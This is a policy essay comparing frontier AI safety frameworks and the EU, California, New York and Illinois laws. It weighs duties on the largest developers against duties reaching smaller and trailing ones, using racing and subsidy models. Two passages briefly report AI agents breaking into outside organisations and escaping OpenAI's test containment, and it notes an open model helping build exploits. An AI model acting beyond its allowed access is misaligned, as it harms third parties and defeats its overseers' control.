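The frontier safety framework is the clearest candidate for a safety practice that spread by imitation. In this document, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

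Governments were also pushing developers to publish, so that order is not clear evidence of copying. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a meeting in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. The deadline explains this timing better than imitation does, although Anthropic's document may well have influenced what the others wrote. California has since passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish frameworks, so new ones there are weak evidence of whether companies copy one another.

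A published framework is also only weak evidence of safe conduct, because a company can rewrite it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The simulated hubs that are committed to safety never drop that commitment. Making caution depend on the size of a lead is closer to how developers behave in the equilibrium models. The top companies are so close that Anthropic might seldom have a lead it considers significant.

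In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Within days Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. There was no government deadline to explain OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI also can't have been copying a success, because the commitment had not had time to affect Anthropic's income. The pledge looks more like the conditional strategy, or like the way players in the network experiments responded to their neighbours' conduct.

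Shared pressure may also have played a part. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed Amodei's call for slower development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back together without imitating one another.

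Companies can follow each other just as quickly on matters other than safety. In July 2026, after the White House threatened to restrict Chinese models, NVIDIA's chief executive posted a letter opposing limits on open models. Google and OpenAI joined the first signatories the next day, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The companies may have been following their peers, but they were also reacting to the same threat.

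Capability seems to spread among developers more reliably than safeguards do. Kimi K3 set a new standard for open-weight models on cyber tasks, but The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not stop it from helping testers develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Customers also sometimes have a reason to prefer fewer safeguards. When the AI platform Hugging Face came under cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the request. @IT reports that Hugging Face then turned to an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI. If developers copy whatever wins customers, episodes like this would encourage them to loosen their safeguards, even where a refusal was meant to prevent misuse.

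## The case for placing legal duties on the largest developers

Governments can require safety practices instead of waiting for developers to copy them from one another. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that put special safety duties on only a small number of AI developers. The usual argument for such laws is that the gravest risks appear first in the most advanced systems, and that the few companies building them can afford to comply. This argument doesn't rely on networks or imitation.

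### Few companies and few inspectors

California's SB 53 (2025) concentrates on the leading developers for now. In the law's findings, the Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then. The Illinois General Assembly's bill defines "catastrophic" as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

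Regulators would have few leading developers to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that these runs use huge amounts of computing power and energy, which regulators can track. By the companies' own accounts, the AI agents that broke into outside organisations in incidents disclosed in 2026 belonged to two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

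Ball and Ramakrishnan add that officials who understand frontier AI are scarce, and that a law covering hundreds of companies would spread them too thinly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the risks. It points to the securities industry, where Congress lets an industry-run body write and enforce many of the rules. Lawfare describes a similar proposal for AI that the US executive branch is considering. All frontier developers would have to follow the body's rules, and a government agency would supervise the body.

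### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Under most proposals, whether a developer has to comply depends on its model, usually on how much computation went into training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the duty on the company instead. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

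They object to training compute mainly because it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used far less than $10^{26}$ operations in training, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A compute threshold can therefore miss a capable model. As computing gets cheaper, it will also cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

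Training compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, failed experiments, or learning that continues after a model's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

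A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Worse, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one would subject them to regulation.

Their other argument is that some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both. Many small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model. They compare AI developers to banks, which can quickly make a sound product risky by changing how they operate. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it is made, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time.

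Regulating the company also means that regulators don't have to decide what counts as a new model. A developer could regularly report any major new capabilities it had found, whether they came from a new model or changes to an old one. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, and say they could range from disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants. They accept that their approach might not be enough if dangerous capabilities became common outside the largest firms.

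Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to them, but the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, favours the kind of trigger they reject. It wants a federal agency to define frontier AI by its dangerous capabilities and keep the definition up to date. It notes that EU law already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and lets the European Commission change the compute threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. Such updates would help with an outdated threshold, but developers would still have an incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities unless the law also required them to test.

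### How four laws choose their targets

The table shows the laws as of late 2026. In the three American states, a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Who has special duties | Main duties | Maximum fine | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk": presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations, or designated by the Commission | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
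| California SB 53 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties for large ones | All: report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Large: also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | All: report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large: also publish a framework, register, and send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
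| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to California's. Large: also pay for a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

A developer can contest the EU presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The American laws lack this flexibility, so a company with no model above $10^{26}$ operations has no duties under any of them, however large its revenue.

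California adopted this design after the veto. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 is much narrower than the earlier bill and relies mainly on transparency. New York then repealed and replaced the first version of its own law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the state counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training, towards a model's total computation. This settles one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions, but the total leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, which is part of what made o1 so capable.

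Illinois followed the same template, and its main addition was a requirement for audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the other two states don't require them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

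These state laws are a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies. They cover developers based on training compute, but many of the duties concern the company's conduct. New York's law, for example, requires large developers to explain how they govern themselves and protect unreleased models, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of compromise as a possible step towards the regulation of companies that they want.

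### Who falls under them

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies that both Infobae and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* say must register in New York by 1 January 2027. Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million, so their status depends only on whether they have trained a model above the compute threshold. Companies don't always publish how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that compute rules in Europe and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported figures.

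The group will probably grow. The same paper estimates that the computation used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose largest model is now at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months. The revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, counting any system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. Epoch AI found the leading open-weight models to be about four months behind, so they would qualify regardless of how much computation they needed or how much their developers earned.

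Congress may regulate the same developers as the states. The proposed FRONTIER Act would cover only developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in areas such as audits and incident reports, but one of its sponsors now proposes to let stronger state laws stand.

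### Two invented developers

Suppose a company called Harrow earns $40 billion a year and competes in 30 markets. It spends $2 billion a year on many modest general-purpose AI models, the largest of which took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Finch is a start-up with $20 million in revenue. It had $600 million of investors' money to spend this year and spent most of it on one frontier model, which took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train. Both companies sell their models in the EU and in all three states.

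| Rule | Harrow | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates one of them | All the systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 53 | None | Model and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Model and incident reports, but no framework or registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | The lighter duties, with no audit |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger | Covered | Not covered |

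If the aim is to supervise the most capable systems, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers the wrong company. It exempts Finch, which has the frontier model, and covers Harrow, which spends more. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the amount is only an illustration, and they also suggest combining tests of spending and computation. A law that applied to companies meeting either test would cover both Harrow and Finch.

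The American laws apply to Finch, but lightly. California fines only large frontier developers, so Finch would not be fined there for missing a report. In the EU, a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover would be trivial, but the alternative maximum of €15 million is most of what it earns in a year.

Companies like Finch are probably rare, because a frontier model costs so much to train. But investors sometimes fund a model long before customers pay for it, and revenue is then a poor measure of what a company can build or which rules it can afford to follow.

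### Size, compute and influence

With its 30 markets, Harrow is more likely than Finch to be a hub, so the network simulations suggest securing it first. But the American laws put no duties on Harrow and instead put them on Finch, which might have only three rivals.

The EU comes closest to measuring influence. One criterion for designating a model is its reach, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. One of Harrow's models would probably meet that threshold. But business users are customers, and they may not compete with the developer or imitate it.

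Compute thresholds may cover some hubs anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best-connected model suppliers on Cen and colleagues' map, though that map leaves out competition.

The case for regulating frontier developers may not depend on hubs. If a law covers every company capable of causing a catastrophe, it doesn't matter whether anyone else copies them. Complete coverage does matter, though. Suppose eight frontier developers all race one another, with the payoffs of the short race and a disaster probability of 0.5, and the law holds all but one of them to safety. Seven safe developers are much better than none, but the exempt one wins every race it enters. It earns about 529 a round by skipping precautions, compared with 357 if it is safe too, while the other seven earn about 308 each.

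Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that a rule for everyone does far more than restraint by one company. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at one of them ruins all three. When they race, it takes them 18 months to go from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Limiting capability research at all three labs stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one lab slows to that pace, the others also slow down, but by less. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions borrowed from a scenario, so the comparison between racing and restraint is more informative than the exact figures.

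None of the four laws limits speed, however. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. The same reasoning applies to the four laws. Even if every lab kept going at full speed, requiring each to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75 to about 54 per cent.

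The state laws don't require that either. They mostly hold developers to their own promises. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* replies that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate, and that the three leading developers have all retreated from or worked around their own commitments. The EU Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. Still, a company that has to publish a safety policy is much less constrained than the committed safe developer in the simulations.

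The fines are also small compared with what a developer in the model can gain by skipping precautions. A safe hub with ten safe neighbours could raise its income by 48 per cent that way. A $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and less for a larger one. Even the EU's 3 per cent is far below the gain in the model, although the Commission can also make a developer withdraw a model from the market, which could cost it much more.

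In the simulations, companies outside the law would copy those inside it only if the regulated companies visibly prospered. A safe hub with ten neighbours, two of them safe, could spend about 40 a round on compliance before it earned less than its unsafe neighbours. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents should cost a large developer much less than that, relative to its income. The main danger to its influence is losing the prize to unsafe rivals. If none of its neighbours were safe, hardly anyone would copy it, however cheap compliance was.

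The regulated companies might also prosper for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were successful before any of these laws took effect, and a start-up could copy their products without their precautions. Safety would spread as it does in the model only if the start-up copied a rival's whole way of working.

Disclosure might do more, because people in the network experiments responded mainly to their neighbours' conduct. Published frameworks show developers what their rivals have promised, but it is harder to see whether rivals keep those promises. An independent audit could help if competitors could read the results. However, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law allows for some redactions and requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years.

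## The case for duties that reach smaller and trailing developers

Laws that put duties only on the largest developers leave everyone else free to move faster. Critics say such laws can let a less careful company take the lead, that dangerous capabilities soon reach exempt developers, and that no country can bind another's developers. Others make the opposite complaint, that heavy duties protect the largest companies from competition.

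### When a duty slows only the leader

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. Its reason is that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

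How big a lead would a developer need to survive a duty that slowed nobody else? Suppose the leader would finish in $R$ months at full speed and its rival $G$ months later. If the duty cuts the leader's speed by a fraction $d$, the leader needs $R/(1-d)$ months. It loses if that is longer than $R+G$, which means

$$G < \frac{d}{1-d}\,R.$$

If the leader is 18 months from finishing, a 10 per cent cut in its speed delays it by 2 months, so any rival less than 2 months behind overtakes it.

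Constant speed is a pessimistic assumption. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab's computing power keeps growing while it waits, and extra research compute has diminishing returns. Gan calculates that halving a lab's research compute delays its arrival from 18 months to only 22.1 months. The same formula gives the other figures in the last column.

| Cut imposed on the leader | Lead needed if speed falls by that share | Lead needed in Gan's model if research compute falls by that share |
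|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 0.6 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 4.1 months |

The top closed developers are only days or weeks apart, so even a 10 per cent cut could make one of them lose the lead. The best open-weight models are about four months behind, so the leader would stay ahead of them after a 10 per cent cut on either calculation, but after a 25 per cent cut only in Gan's model.

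The risk that a duty lets a rival overtake therefore depends on how far behind the nearest developer not covered by the law is. A duty on one company exposes it to rivals a few weeks behind, but if the duty covers all the leading companies, their nearest uncovered rival is about four months behind. Nobody seems to have measured how much existing laws slow developers down. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents probably slow a large company by far less than 10 per cent, but waiting for outside approval before each release could slow it much more.

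A duty that binds only the leader also gives trailing developers more reason to skip precautions. A leader that is free to respond can speed up when a rival does and keep its lead, but if the law prevents this, a rival that skips precautions may win.

A lab can lose its lead without making the world less safe. In Gan's model, if one lab almost stops its capability research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about 27 per cent of the reduction from binding all three labs to the same limit. The other two labs also cut their capability research, from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. If the first lab's cut is small, though, its rivals speed up when winning is worth less than three times what each lab would keep without winning.

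Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed, so rivals can't respond by cutting precautions, the response critics fear most. Armstrong and colleagues' model allows that response, and in it, applying duties only to the leader sometimes makes a disaster more likely.

The usual reply is that a leader far enough ahead can delay without losing its lead. Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. On the calculation above, the significant lead this promise depends on would have to be longer than the delay the precautions cause.

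GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists several safeguards that Anthropic promises regardless of its lead or what its competitors do, including filters and access controls on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

### Capabilities that outrun the thresholds

A law that binds every leading developer today may miss equally dangerous models next year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that now takes $10^{26}$ operations to train would take $10^{25}$ in about 7 to 25 months. A developer could then train it with a tenth of the compute that triggers the American laws. Eventually, small clusters that no regulator monitors might be enough to train it.

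Trailing developers can also take shortcuts. One is distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that Chinese labs use it to stay close behind American ones despite having less compute. Another shortcut is to give a model more computation while it answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would otherwise need $10^{26}$ training operations might need only $10^{24}$ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts.

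*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker's conclusion that hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), instead suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ operations, for models trained to benefit from long computation when answering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators use broad capability tests to update the threshold quickly, but advises against letting those tests trigger a pause directly, because they can miss unknown dangers.

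The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute thresholds with capability thresholds.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a threshold set below the frontier could burden developers unnecessarily, and treats compute as most useful for identifying which models need a closer look. That suggests a two-step rule, in which a low compute threshold determines who has to test a model and the test results determine who has heavier duties. Compulsory testing would also answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that developers might avoid looking for dangerous capabilities.

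A capability test still misses any developer that the rule exempts. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the Trump administration's voluntary testing scheme applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but not to American open-weight models. This gap is serious if open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

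Supporters of duties on the largest developers can reply that a few months' warning is still useful. If the leading companies have to test their models, governments and software makers can find out what a new capability does and prepare before exempt developers have it. But the delay doesn't remove the danger from later models.

Diffusion could slow the race. If all the labs in Gan's model published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace that was jointly best for them. But real releases are late and incomplete, and Gan's model doesn't include foreign rivals.

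### Rivals outside the country

A government can extend a duty to its own trailing developers, but not so easily to foreign ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state, but that doing so between states is much harder. It notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

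Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes combining mandatory testing of American models with tighter export controls on advanced chips, coordinated among allies. In the two-firm calculation, testing increases the delay $d$ and chip controls increase the gap $G$. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up. This approach works only if compute remains scarce and important, and the estimates of algorithmic progress give reason to doubt that it will.

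*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the case for dropping safety rules to stay ahead. That case holds only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

The first two conditions are hard to meet, given what is known about the race. Light reporting duties probably slow developers very little, so repealing them would gain little. Leads at the top have also tended to last only weeks. But if AI development has a finishing line, as in Han and colleagues' short race, a lead only has to last until someone crosses it, and a delay of a few weeks at the wrong moment could lose the race. The jurisdiction objection is therefore strongest against duties that cause long delays close to such a line.

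The risk of a slowdown also depends on how foreign developers keep up. The blog post *America First* points out that if Chinese labs make progress mainly by distilling American models, they may be unable to take the lead when American progress slows, because once they caught up they would have nothing better to copy. Chhabra treats distillation as a threat to the American lead, but Chinese labs' dependence on it would make a slowdown less risky. If those labs can also advance on their own, they might still overtake American developers.

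Some safety duties even help the leader stay ahead. For example, protecting a model from theft slows down anyone who hoped to steal it, at home or abroad.

### Rules that protect incumbents

Some critics want the law to reach smaller developers, but others fear it will drive them out of the market. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

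*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter article from September 2026, argues that the companies whose engineering caused the Hugging Face breach have largely written the response to it. Audits, embedded evaluators and a legal duty of care require lawyers and compliance staff, which the big labs can afford. The article adds that these proposals don't address the failure in how OpenAI contained its agents during tests.

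In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe says he thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but notes that cheaper rivals threaten their business. A company can benefit from a rule that is also justified, so its motives don't determine whether the rule is good.

Secrecy can also give incumbents an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its rules for reviewing frontier models, and that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones.

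One objection is that small firms should be exempt because compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. A $2 million audit would cost Finch, the invented start-up with a frontier model, 10 per cent of its annual revenue, but it would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 0.4 per cent. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

The proposed FRONTIER Act does this in tiers. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary from September 2026, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. A licensed outside organisation would also have to judge whether the framework is *adequate*, but only for the very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years.

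According to the commentary, too few organisations may get a licence, and developers could then wait months for an assessment while their money runs out. The bill would have a government watchdog check each year whether there are enough assessors. That should help, but a shortage could still do harm before Congress responded.

Exemptions protect new entrants by leaving open the gap that the displacement argument relies on. A company that had spent $9 billion could have a model as capable as the leader's and still avoid the adequacy review. Protecting entrants would conflict less with closing that gap if duties depended on capability, and revenue affected only who pays for them. Finch would then face the same tests as a large company, and the government could pay most of the cost.

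### Ways to combine the two aims

Each design makes sense on a different view of the race.

| Design | Whom it reaches | View of the race behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Light duties for all frontier developers, heavy ones for the largest | Mostly companies at the front | Danger appears first at the front, or others copy the leaders |
| Duties based on capability | Any developer with a dangerous model | Followers become dangerous soon after leaders |
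| Duties on compute providers | Anyone who needs a large cluster | Compute remains the bottleneck |
| Cheaper compute for the leader | The leader | A wide gap lets the leader be careful |
| Payments for safety in trailing firms | Firms behind the leader | Cost, more than the prize, keeps them from being careful |

Duties on compute providers would make cloud companies check who is training large models on their machines. The checks would cover even a start-up with little revenue as soon as it rented a big cluster, and a regulator would have only a few suppliers to supervise. But the checks would miss training on small private clusters and couldn't control what people do with a model after downloading it.

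Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade instead. Leading labs want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return for the exemption, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal treats the race as a contest for users as well as capability, and it depends on evaluators catching dangerous models before release.

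Subsidies could support safety without slowing anyone down, but it matters who gets them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when competing firms pay different prices for compute. Each firm divides its compute between performance $p$ and safety $s$:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}.$$

$X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how productive that compute is. Safety $s$ is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so $s = 10$ means a 91 per cent chance of avoiding one. A higher $\theta$ means that capable systems are harder to keep safe. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 2$, a firm that quadruples its compute for both doubles its performance but halves its odds of avoiding a disaster, for example from 10 to 5. Cheaper compute can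 therefore make a race more dangerous by letting firms use more of it.

In Jensen and colleagues' main comparison, one firm is twice as productive as the other, either can cause a disaster, and a subsidy halves one firm's compute price. When $\theta$ is low, subsidizing the trailing firm is better, because both firms are willing to invest in safety and a wide gap would push the weaker one to cut corners. When $\theta$ is fairly high, subsidizing the leader is better, because a bigger lead lets it spend more on safety. At very high values, no subsidy is best. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader is better whenever capability makes safety harder. These results come from solving the model for many sets of values, and the paper doesn't offer a general proof.

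If the firms differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose, even if the other is more cautious. The firm with less to lose responds more strongly to competition, so a bigger lead does more to make it careful.

These subsidies make all compute cheaper, and a firm can spend the savings on speed. A contract could instead give a firm cheap compute only if it met a safety standard, but Jensen and colleagues leave that for later work.

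A payment tied to safety could be expensive. In the earlier example with a safe leader that needs only 80 steps instead of 100, the trailing developer earns 1 a round if it is safe and 75.6 if it skips precautions. Refunding its safety costs would add only 1 a round. To keep it safe, a funder would have to pay about 75 a round, or roughly 6,000 over a race with a prize of 10,000. Refunds would therefore work mainly for firms that can't afford precautions, and would do little to deter firms that skip them to win.
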